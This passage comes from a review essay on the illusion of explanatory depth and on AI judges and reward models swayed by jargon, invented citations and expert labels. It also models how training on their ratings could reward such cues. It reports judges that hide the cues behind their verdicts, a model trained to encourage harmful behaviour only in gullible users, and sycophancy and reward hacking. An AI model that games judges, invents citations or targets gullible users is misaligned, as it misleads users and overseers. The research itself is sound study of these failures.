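A more serious objection is that people may interpret the question differently from the researchers. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Likewise, someone who rates their understanding of zippers at 5 may mean that they know what a zipper does and how to use one. When the researchers ask for a chain of causes, the person realizes that "understand" meant something else and lowers the rating to 3, perhaps without learning anything about their own knowledge.

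Rozenblit and Keil tried to keep people from using the everyday sense of "understand" by training them on the rating scale. The instructions explained how a crossbow works and gave examples of low, medium and high levels of understanding. This should have made it clear that the ratings were about mechanisms, but people may still have reverted to the everyday sense while rating 48 items in a row.

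Wilson's main experiment bears on the objection, although it wasn't designed to test it. The students rated 12 devices, explained six, and then rated the other six again without explaining them. Their ratings of the unexplained devices fell from about 4.1 to about 3.2, a larger drop than for the devices they had explained. If people lower a rating only because they have found gaps in a particular explanation, the ratings of the unexplained devices should have fallen less. The result makes more sense if the students had learned something general, either that they overrate their knowledge or that the researchers set a high bar for understanding, but the experiment can't show which.

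The order of the ratings may have contributed. The students rated each explained device right after writing about it, but rated the unexplained devices only after writing all six explanations. In 2023 experiments by Meyers and colleagues, which Wilson reviews, people explained just one item and then rated six, and their ratings of the unexplained items also fell. In another set of six preregistered experiments, explaining one phenomenon led people to lower their ratings of unrelated ones, so the effect isn't confined to similar household gadgets.

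Some of the drop occurs even when people don't try to explain anything. In two of their experiments, Meyers and colleagues had a control group copy out an explanation instead of writing their own. The control group's ratings also fell, though by less. Copying a real explanation might show people what they didn't know, or just make it clearer what the researchers were asking.

Wilson also found that students lowered their ratings more when their explanations were worse. Ratings fell by about a third of a point more for every ten-percentage-point decrease in the share of the possible information that students thought they had given. Ratings also fell more when research assistants counted fewer causal links in the explanation. These results fit the idea that people notice the gaps in what they have written, but they also fit the objection, since people who know little about the mechanism would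 lower their ratings most when they realize that the question is about mechanisms.

The objection doesn't apply to the bicycle study, because a chain around both wheels is wrong on any reading of the question. The study shows that people's knowledge of mechanisms is often shallow, but not that they had claimed otherwise. The illusion seems to combine real overconfidence with vagueness about what it means to understand something. That vagueness can do harm by itself. A patient who says they understand a drug, meaning only that they know when to take it, can't tell when a chatbot's account of how the drug works is wrong.

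The correction also partly fades. In a second experiment, Wilson brought people back after a week and found that some of the drop remained, both for devices they had explained and for new ones. Explaining then lowered their ratings again, by more than the first time.

### The attempt to moderate political views

Philip Fernbach, Steven Sloman and two colleagues extended the idea to politics in 2013, in a paper whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. They suspected that people hold extreme views on policies partly because they think they understand how the policies would work. People who had to explain a policy in detail rated their understanding lower and then took a more moderate position, but people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not become more moderate. This suggests that people have to notice the gaps in their understanding,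 and that thinking longer about a policy isn't enough.

In 2021, the psychologists Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered attempts to replicate these findings, with about a thousand people in total. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, but this time their positions stayed as extreme as before.

That result suggests that showing readers how little they know may not make them more careful. People can admit that they don't understand how a carbon tax works and still support it just as strongly, perhaps because their support never depended on knowing how it works. A reader might likewise admit to not following a chatbot's explanation and still accept its conclusion.

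### When somebody else does the explaining

In most of these experiments, people rated their understanding of a device before anyone had explained it to them. But someone who has asked a chatbot how a device works has just read an explanation, and may have learned enough to justify higher confidence.

According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially likely to overestimate how well they understand a topic when someone explains it to them. If they understand it on one level, such as what happens when a ball falls, they assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

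Researchers have connected the illusion with chatbots since at least 2024, when Elsayed and Verheyen presented *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* at a cognitive science conference. But most experiments on AI explanations measure whether people accept an answer, not whether they think they understand it.

One such experiment, from 2026, put people in the position of a user who can't check an AI's solution to a problem. Each person saw one kind of explanation, and the researchers measured how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Some people saw the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before answering. Others saw a summary of the trace, or an explanation the model wrote after answering. Another group saw arguments for and against the answer.

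Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, much as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment on reliance. Only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because a one-sided explanation gives readers reasoning to follow and no reason to doubt it, while an opposing argument points out where the answer could be wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the other groups felt they understood more. They may have accepted the answers because a long explanation looked like the work of a competent system.

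Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked whether explanations that score well on quality also help with decisions. They trained a forecasting program to predict a French household's electricity use one week ahead. They then used SHAP, a standard method, to calculate how much each input, such as the previous week's use, raised or lowered the forecast. Two language models turned these numbers into prose of at most 200 words, using a method whose explanations had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier work.

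No people took part in the experiments. The same two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for non-expert readers and made all 2,730 judgments. In the first of five tasks, they had to say whether each forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecast and the inputs, and sometimes more:

| Additional information | Correct judgments | Average confidence |
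|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| Influence of each input | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| The program's overall accuracy | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| Both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Both, and the written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

The explanation did not improve the AI judges' accuracy. But with or without it, they did worse than if they had always answered "5–15%", which would have been right 48% of the time (29 of the 60 forecasts). The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a competent reader would benefit. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the explanation halved the odds of a correct judgment or raised them by almost half.

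Lukassen and colleagues conclude from all five tasks that the explanations inflated confidence without improving accuracy, and they attribute this to the presence of text rather than its content. The first task supports this only weakly. Confidence rose by about half a point when the judges received both sets of numbers, and the explanation added another 0.11, which wasn't statistically significant. The most worrying result is that, in a task with abnormal inputs, judges were less likely to flag unreliable forecasts when they had an explanation, apparently because the prose made the strange inputs sound reasonable.

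Models aren't people, and these two were already old by 2026, so the results are better treated as a reason to run the same tasks with human readers. Some research with people points in the same direction. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

### Liking an explanation and feeling that one understands

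In the illusion of explanatory depth, people overrate their own understanding. They can do this after reading an excellent explanation that they only partly grasped, or without having read any explanation. The seductive allure effect is a different mistake, in which readers overrate an explanation because it mentions the brain. The two are easy to confuse because both can leave a reader pleased with a bad explanation.

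Satisfaction with an explanation and the feeling of understanding it can move in opposite directions. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced plain words with jargon in circular explanations, people found them more satisfying but harder to understand. These readers apparently assumed that the writer understood something they knew they didn't. The neuroscience meta-analysis combined ratings of satisfaction and felt understanding, so its average can't show whether irrelevant neuroscience affects one more than the other.

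They could also reinforce each other. Suppose a chatbot says that a medicine helps people sleep "by regulating the circadian pathway." The phrase makes the explanation look complete. A reader who has heard of circadian rhythms feels able to follow it, and so sees little reason to open the source or ask what the medicine does to the pathway. If they tried to explain the answer to a friend, they would find they could only repeat the phrase.

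If that is right, plain language may be riskier than jargon. Scharrer and colleagues found that easy texts made laypeople rely more on their own judgment, so a wrong answer could be harder to catch when it is simple and fluent than when it is technical.

There is evidence for parts of this sequence. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. But they didn't test whether participants could explain the answer, so the confidence may have come from trust in the AI rather than from a sense of understanding. None of these studies measured felt understanding, actual understanding and checking in the same people, so the link between them is untested.

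A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a false sense of understanding keeps people from checking answers. Researchers could give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers, with working links to sources. One group would explain each answer in their own words, without looking at it, before deciding whether to accept it. Another group would spend the same time copying the answer out. If a false sense of understanding does keep people from checking, the first group should lower their ratings of how well they understood, and should open more sources and accept fewer wrong answers than the second group. If their ratings fell but they checked no more than the second group, the result would resemble Crawford and Ruscio's, in which people knew they didn't understand and carried on anyway.

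## Do reward models and AI judges fall for the same cues?

Reward models and AI judges, which stand in for human raters, also respond to authority cues, though not always the way people do. In one experiment, reward models were much more tolerant of needless jargon than people were. In another, AI judges often preferred a false answer with an invented reference to a true answer without one. In other experiments, however, references made little difference to AI judges. The result seems to depend as much on the design of the test as on the model.

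### Adding jargon and little else

Two answers to the same question usually differ in many ways, so a judge's choice doesn't show which difference decided it. To isolate one feature at a time, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had the language model GPT-4o rewrite its own answers. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. It rewrote each answer with specialist terms, then rewrote that version in simple words. Rewriting always changes a few other things by accident, so the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

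Their example is a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the other version, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis." (Lipolysis is the breakdown of fat, so the jargon does hint at how exercise affects weight.)

Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two measures for each reward model. If Δsᵢ is the score of the jargon version minus the score of the plain version in pair i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, then:

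skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − 1[people preferred the jargon version of pair i]|

Skew is how often the model prefers jargon, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues judge skew against the rate at which humans prefer jargon. The ideal skew isn't necessarily zero or 50%, because jargon sometimes suits a question.

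People preferred the jargon version in 19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear majority (20.9%). The four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, chose it in 47.5% of pairs on average. That is more than twice as often as people did, though the models didn't favor jargon overall. They also disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs.

That is about as much disagreement as chance would produce. A model that chose jargon at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people in about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). A model that always chose the plain answer would disagree in only 21%. The reward models showed no sign of choosing jargon more often when people preferred it.

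The human judgments used as the standard are uncertain. Judging by the paper's figure for agreement between annotators, all three chose the same answer in only about a third of the 91 pairs, so some of the majorities could easily have gone the other way. The annotators were online workers in the United States and Britain, and specialists might have liked the technical versions more.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same test on three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges' preferences also differed from people's, but most of all in favoring longer answers and vague answers.

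### How a slight tilt in the data can become a strong preference

The researchers examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data to see where the models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators preferred that answer 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can turn annotators' weak preference for jargon into a fixed rule. In the Bradley-Terry formula, if annotators choose the jargon version of an answer 54.4% of the time, jargon earns a bonus of 0.18 points. A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so when two answers are otherwise equal, that bonus ranks the jargon version first in every pair.

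A small preference has more influence when there is little else to choose between, so the effect is weaker in practice, where answers are never exactly equal. The difference is clearest with lists. In the training data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. When GPT-4o rewrote answers so that the list was almost the only difference, the reward models chose the one with the list 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, so this flaw isn't unique to reward models.

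A reward model can also give credit to the wrong feature. Suppose that answers with jargon were preferred slightly more often because their writers knew more and covered the question better. A model that can't judge coverage well may learn to reward the technical terms instead, because they are easier to detect. It will then reward them even in answers that don't cover the question well.

A bias in a reward model's scores can grow further when developers train a language model on them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested this by adding a deliberately useless preference to otherwise sensible data. In a fifth of the data, the preferred answer was the one with more words like "very" and "absolutely." The language model trained on the resulting scores first learned to do its tasks, then began overusing those words and getting more of the tasks wrong. Its performance also declined, though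 by less, when the useless preference made up a tenth of the data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small quirks in their training data. Across the five features they studied, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. But the jargon figures don't show amplification, since the models chose jargon slightly less often in the rewritten pairs (47.5%) than annotators had in the training data (54.4%). People's preference for jargon fell much further, to 20.9% in the rewritten pairs.

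The researchers suggest that people noticed the jargon more when it was almost the only difference between the answers. Jargon may also have come with more substance in the training data, or suited more of the questions there. If so, the reward models learned a pattern that was roughly true of their data, then applied it to answers where jargon added nothing.

### Retraining on counterexamples

If reward models learned to tolerate jargon from their training data, further training on counterexamples might correct this. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the answer that annotators had rejected. They kept the annotators' choice, so each new pair showed a plain answer preferred to one with jargon. They made 750 such pairs, added 250 ordinary examples to keep the mixture realistic, and trained the reward models further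 on all of them.

After retraining against jargon alone, the models' preference for it fell by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1), to about the human rate. Their disagreement with people fell by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Retraining against jargon, length and vagueness together reduced the jargon bias nearly as much.

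Retraining on a small amount of data improved the models a lot, but they probably still didn't distinguish appropriate jargon from inappropriate jargon. Their choices differed from people's in at least a third of pairs, as would be expected if they chose jargon as often as people did but on unrelated questions.

In every new training example, the answer with added jargon was the worse one, so a model could learn to treat technical language as a bad sign rather than just ignore it. That would be a mistake when a question needs technical language. RewardBench might reveal serious damage of this kind, but the researchers call it a coarse measure. GPT-4o also wrote both the new training examples and the test pairs from the same instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style of adding jargon. Testing the models on technical answers written by human experts would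 help settle both doubts.

### False answers with invented references

Needless jargon makes an answer worse to read, but an invented reference can make a false answer look true. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented references have this effect on AI judges. They gave the judges one right and one wrong answer to each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model had added invented references and scholarly phrasing to the wrong answers without changing their claims.

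One question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong answer is that "Sokolov et al. documented that phones die if charged past 100%" in a 2021 paper.

The judges were instructed to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias. In a second condition, the instructions also included a warning about authority bias, which said that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct. In a third, the judge reviewed its verdict for bias, then decided again. The last column comes from a separate test, also built from TruthfulQA, in which the wrong answers sounded certain but had no references, and the right ones sounded hesitant.

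| Judge | Invented references | With a warning | With a review | Certain tone instead, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

The figures are the share of questions on which the judge picked the right answer. Gemma did no better than chance with invented references.

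Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the original answers, so the table can't show directly how many mistakes the references caused. The last column, where the wrong answers merely sounded certain, is a rough substitute. All three judges were right over 92% of the time there, so they apparently had most of the facts they needed. Their accuracy was 20 to 42 percentage points lower when the wrong answers had references. The rewriting may have differed between the two tests in other ways, but so large a gap is hard to explain without the references.

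The researchers also made the right answers plainer or more casual, so the judges may have been marking down a casual style as well as rewarding a scholarly one, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In real use, a right answer may have references too, which would make the comparison less uneven.

This design also makes the warning look more useful than it may be. The right answer was always the plain one, so a judge that rejected every answer with a reference would have scored 100%. The test shows that a warning can stop judges from trusting invented references, but not that they can still give proper credit to real ones. The warning fixed 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, and the totals imply that it caused only three new ones.

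### A judge that spots the fake and keeps its verdict

When Claude reviewed its verdicts, it corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes. It often recognized that the reference was invented and the claim false, but it typically still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased, because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

Yin and colleagues' example involves a real paper. The question asks what link was confirmed by Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the medical journal *The Lancet*. One answer hesitantly says there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The other says Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism in 1998. The judge chose the second. In its review, it wrote that the journal had retracted the paper and that Wakefield had committed fraud, but concluded that the choice "seems based on relevance to the question rather than authority bias."

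The question is partly to blame, since it presupposes that the paper confirmed something. But the judge also had to review whether its verdict was biased, when it should have checked whether the chosen answer was true. Bias concerns why the judge chose an answer, and the judge saw its earlier choice without any reasons, so it had to guess at the motive. Under the instructions, it also had to conclude that there was no bias if the case was ambiguous. A judge could follow these instructions correctly and leave the verdict unchanged even if it knew the answer was false.

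Claude's accuracy after the review was nearly the same whether the researchers told it that another model had made the choice (83.4%) or that the choice was its own (83.8%), so favoring its own verdict doesn't explain the failure. The review helped less when it didn't name the cue. When it asked only about "any systematic bias," accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.8%.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that the reasons an AI judge gives for its choice can entirely omit a cue that influenced it. They gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and labeled each answer with a source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as being from an unknown source, but only 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. This difference of 18 percentage points fell to 7 when the label named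 an ordinary human author instead of an expert.

An expert's name is some evidence that an answer is good, so a judge that treated the labels as accurate had a reason to use them, but its explanations should then have mentioned them. GPT-4o's explanations didn't mention the labels in any experiment, and neither did those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given similar labels but not the expert one. Both models' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, so a developer checking them for bias would have found nothing wrong.

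Letting a judge gather its own evidence may not solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a single case in which an AI judge had to assess whether another AI system had correctly moved a database. The judge had seen a false note from a supposed expert. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, which should have exposed the note as false, but it still deferred to the note and failed the system with a score of 0.70. A judge that hadn't seen the note gave 0.99.

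### Why have other studies found that references hardly matter?

By 2024, researchers were getting conflicting results on this question. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Guiming Chen and colleagues, compared people with AI judges. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that the study found both susceptible to bias. Their weaknesses included being swayed by authority cues and attractive formatting, and tending to overlook misinformation, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026).

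Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found almost the opposite. They gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two web passages that supported opposite answers. They then altered one passage and measured how often the model sided with it. Adding scientific references had no effect or made the passage less convincing, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Technical language didn't help either, but a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question did.

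References could have much more influence in Yin and colleagues' test than in Wan and colleagues'. Wan and colleagues' passages averaged 365 words and contained plenty of other evidence, so a reference was a small addition. In Yin and colleagues' test, an answer was often a single sentence, and the reference could be most of what distinguished it. Wan and colleagues also told the models to use only the information in the passages, which made it sensible to look for the text that addressed the question most directly. They left the opposing passage unchanged, while Yin and colleagues altered both answers in opposite directions.

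The models had changed too. Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Later models may have learned to give references more weight, perhaps because their training rewarded answers that cited sources, but neither study can test this.

A more recent experiment suggests that the age of the models isn't the whole explanation. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score single answers from 1 to 10, with and without various cues. Their detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Adding a plausible academic citation changed its average score by only about 0.02 points over 4,500 questions. A few scholarly terms raised the average by about 0.17, and a sentence claiming that the answer had been carefully revised raised it by nearly 0.8.

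Framing that weakened an answer's authority lowered its score by 0.79 points on average, and all seven judges in the study penalized unfavorable cues more than they rewarded favorable ones. If this holds for choices between two answers, some of the mistakes in Yin and colleagues' test may have come from making the right answer sound casual. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different judges and wording. Researchers could test it by adding references to one answer without changing the other.

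Models also respond differently to citations. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none. The models answered questions about the claims rather than judging other models' answers. Invented citations beside false claims made three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, less likely to make errors and three others, including both Gemma models, more likely to. The Gemma result is consistent with Gemma's poor performance in Yin and colleagues' test, though the two studies used Gemma models of different sizes.

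Invented citations beside *true* claims increased errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations also increased errors in most of them. Half of the invented citations came from an unrelated field, such as a law journal cited for a medical claim, so suspicion was often reasonable, but a claim can be true even if its citation is bad. A warning against references could make models judge more true claims false, and Yin and colleagues' test couldn't detect this.

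### Where people and AI judges differ

How reward models compare with people on jargon depends on how good the answer is. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' questions had real answers, and reward models tolerated technical language in those answers more than people did. In the scented-candle experiments, people also found complete explanations less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. But jargon made people *more* satisfied with circular explanations, and Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test reward models on those. Reward models' greater tolerance of jargon in good answers therefore doesn't show that they are easier than people to fool with empty ones.

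Reward models also did worse with padding. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer with what was meant to be padding, they preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. But people did see longer answers as more factual in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), an analysis of 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers. The density of numbers and names, a crude measure of fine detail, had almost no connection with how factual an answer seemed. Longer answers often contain more facts, so people may be partly right to see them as more factual.

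References mislead both the public and AI judges, but for different reasons. People who trust a chatbot's citation usually don't know the right answer and don't open the source. The AI judges in Yin and colleagues' test seem to have been able to answer most of the questions correctly, but still chose many false answers that came with references. People with relevant knowledge generally did better in the earlier experiments. In one of these, Hou and colleagues found that trained annotators penalized mismatched citations and AI judges didn't.

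It can also be easier to find out what influenced a person than what influenced an AI judge. Some of Weisberg and colleagues' participants said that they preferred an explanation because it mentioned the brain, whereas the responses of the AI judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested never mentioned the labels that had swayed the verdicts.

On the other hand, AI judges are easier to correct than people. A short warning removed over half of Claude's mistakes, while a video meant to make people less susceptible to simple science summaries did little. But developers have to know which cue to warn about, and the vague review that didn't name one barely helped. They also have to catch the problem early, because an AI judge can apply the same mistaken preference to every comparison in a training run. A group of human annotators at least includes some who dislike jargon or notice a strange reference,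 and their votes weaken the signal a model could learn to exploit.

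## How could training on judges' ratings teach a model to exploit these cues?

If judges give higher ratings to answers with technical terms or references, training on those ratings will make the terms and references more common, even if nobody intends it and whether or not the answers get better. The damage can be small or severe, depending largely on how well judges can assess an answer's quality. A toy model shows why, using illustrative numbers that don't estimate the size of the effects in real training.

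Suppose a judge scores answers like this:

score = a × quality + b × cue

Here a and b are the weights the judge gives to real quality and to a cue, such as jargon, citations or the feeling that an explanation is complete. The cue adds nothing to quality, so it is a false signal whenever b is positive. A specialist might have a high a and a layperson a low one. Real judges don't apply such consistent weights. In the scented-candle experiments, for example, jargon helped only circular explanations, so b would have to change from answer to answer.

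### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a question and the judge picks one. Suppose that quality and the cue vary independently from answer to answer, that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a = 1. The winning score then averages M√(1 + b²), where M is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. On average, quality accounts for 1/(1 + b²) of that score, so:

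expected quality of the winner = M / √(1 + b²)

For 16 answers, M is about 1.77.

| Weight on the cue (b) | Quality of the winner | Amount of the cue in the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

Selection improves quality in every row, but by less as b, the judge's weight on the cue, grows. A judge who weights the cue and quality equally gets about as good an answer from 16 candidates as an unbiased judge would get from six. The winners also contain more of the cue than the average answer does.

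### Moving effort from substance to appearance

Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. A model can spend only so many words and so much computation on an answer, and what it spends on looking well sourced it can't spend on being right. Let x be the share of effort that goes to quality, and suppose that effort has diminishing returns, with quality equal to 2√x and the cue equal to 2√(1 − x). The score is then 2a√x + 2b√(1 − x), which is highest when:

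x = a² / (a² + b²)

With b = 0.5 and a = 1, a model scores highest by putting 80% of its effort into quality. If quality becomes harder to see and a falls to 0.2, that share drops to about 14%, even though the judge's liking for the cue hasn't increased. If a model that had split its effort evenly between quality and the cue is trained to this new optimum, its score rises by 9%, but the quality of its answers falls by nearly half, from 1.41 to 0.74. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where judges can't tell good answers from bad ones.

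Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, develop a more general version, based on an idea they credit to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang assume that an answer has many aspects and that the judge sees only some of them. They prove that a model trained partly on the judge's scores never puts more effort into the unseen aspects than it should, and typically puts in less.

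They are wrong to claim that an aspect the judge can see gets too little effort whenever the judge gives it less weight than it deserves. Suppose that clarity and accuracy matter equally, that the judge sees only clarity and gives it 90% of its proper weight, and that the model's behavior depends half on the judge's weights and half on the proper ones. The effective weights are then 0.95 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. With the square roots used above, clarity gets 78% of the effort when it should get 50%. A judge can undervalue an aspect and still get too much of it, because effort depends on that aspect's weight relative to the others.

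The difficulty of real improvement also affects whether a model learns to exploit these cues. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who want to pass an algorithm's test, and finds that they improve themselves when improvement is easy and manipulate the test when improvement is hard. A language model trained on ratings could similarly learn to give real explanations when it can and jargon when it can't. The candle experiments suggest that judges would rate its answers higher if it did.

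### When an invented citation pays

The effort calculation treats a cue as something the judge simply likes. A citation is different because the judge can look it up. Suppose an invented citation gains g points if nobody checks it and loses L points if somebody does, compared with leaving it out. If the probability of a check is p, the citation gains (1 − p)g − pL on average, which is positive when:

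p < g / (g + L)

In the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations in 9.8% of the answers that had them. At that rate, L has to be more than about 9.2 times g to deter an invented citation. If half the checks miss the problem, perhaps because the judge only glances at the title, L has to be over 19 times g.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of the actual penalty. One citation added 0.37 points of trust, and there was a 0.18-point shortfall for random citations that people had checked. If these are the gain and the penalty, a random citation would raise trust on average unless people checked at least about two-thirds of the time. The shortfall was not statistically significant, so that threshold is uncertain, but a penalty nine times the gain looks unlikely when judges only mark down the answer in front of them.

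Reward models make it harder to deter invented citations, because they usually score an answer without opening its sources. Suppose one in ten citations in the preference data is invented, and the human judges check and penalize citations just enough that an invented one earns nothing on average, while a real one earns g. A reward model that can't tell the two apart by appearance gives both the average bonus, so an invented citation now earns 0.9g, or 90% of what the judges gave a real one.

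Jargon is safer to fake than a citation, because any judge can expose a fake citation by looking it up, but only someone who knows the field will notice a misused term. An explanation that only feels complete may be safer still, because a judge who wrongly believes they understand it could rate the answer higher and be less likely to check it.

Exam-style tests of language models create a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

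### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Training can make a model invent citations more often if some of its answers already contain invented citations and those answers score higher. This can happen even if the model doesn't know the citations are false or intend to deceive anyone, though words like "faking" suggest that it does.

Invented citations come from ordinary language modeling. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different plausible title and a year, and none got either right. They also show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Roughly the same reasoning applies to obscure papers that the training text mentions only once.

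In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that don't.

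Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an invented citation, and these answers score one point higher than the rest, which all score the same. Training with β = 1 raises the share of answers with invented citations to 23%, and β = 3 raises it to 69%. If those answers scored one point lower instead, training with β = 1 would cut their share to 4%. The model doesn't have to represent the citation as false, or represent the judge at all, for these changes to happen.

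Shapira and colleagues' theorem covers any trait, but their experiments tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They had reward models score a mix of answers to questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts. The theorem should also apply to authority cues, but these experiments didn't test them.

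### Telling judges apart

Training on judges with opposite tastes can keep a model from learning to exploit either taste. Suppose half the judges have b = 0.5, half have b = −0.5, and all have a = 1. If the model writes the same way for everyone, using the cue doesn't raise its average rating, so its best strategy is to put all its effort into quality.

The protection disappears if the model can distinguish between the judges. It can then put 20% of its effort into the cue only for the judges who like it, which raises their scores from 2 to 2.24 while quality falls from 2 to 1.79. The other judges still get plain answers, so their scores stay the same. In the citation calculation, if the model could identify the people who never check, it could give them invented citations without risking the penalty, however large.

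A model usually doesn't see who will rate its answer, but questions contain clues. Someone who asks about "hemodynamics" probably knows more medicine than someone who asks about "blood flow problems," and may reasonably want a different kind of answer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers trained a small model on feedback from simulated users in therapy-style chats. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The researchers had made the users easier to tell apart by writing hints into their descriptions, so that some sounded gullible and others independent. The study also tested harmful advice rather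 than jargon or citations.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists have known about the general problem since 1975, when Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the idea and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

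*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which come from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Each has a counterpart among authority cues:

- In the regressional form, the measure is an imperfect guide, so choosing high scores partly means choosing errors. The best-of-n calculation is an example.
- In the causal form, the measure and the goal share a cause. Expertise produces both good answers and fluent jargon, but adding jargon doesn't add expertise.
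- In the extremal form, optimization leads to cases unlike the ones where the pattern held. Two or three references may be a sign of care, while 40 may not be.
- In the adversarial form, something manipulates the measure deliberately. A model that recognized its judges and planned around them would fit this description.

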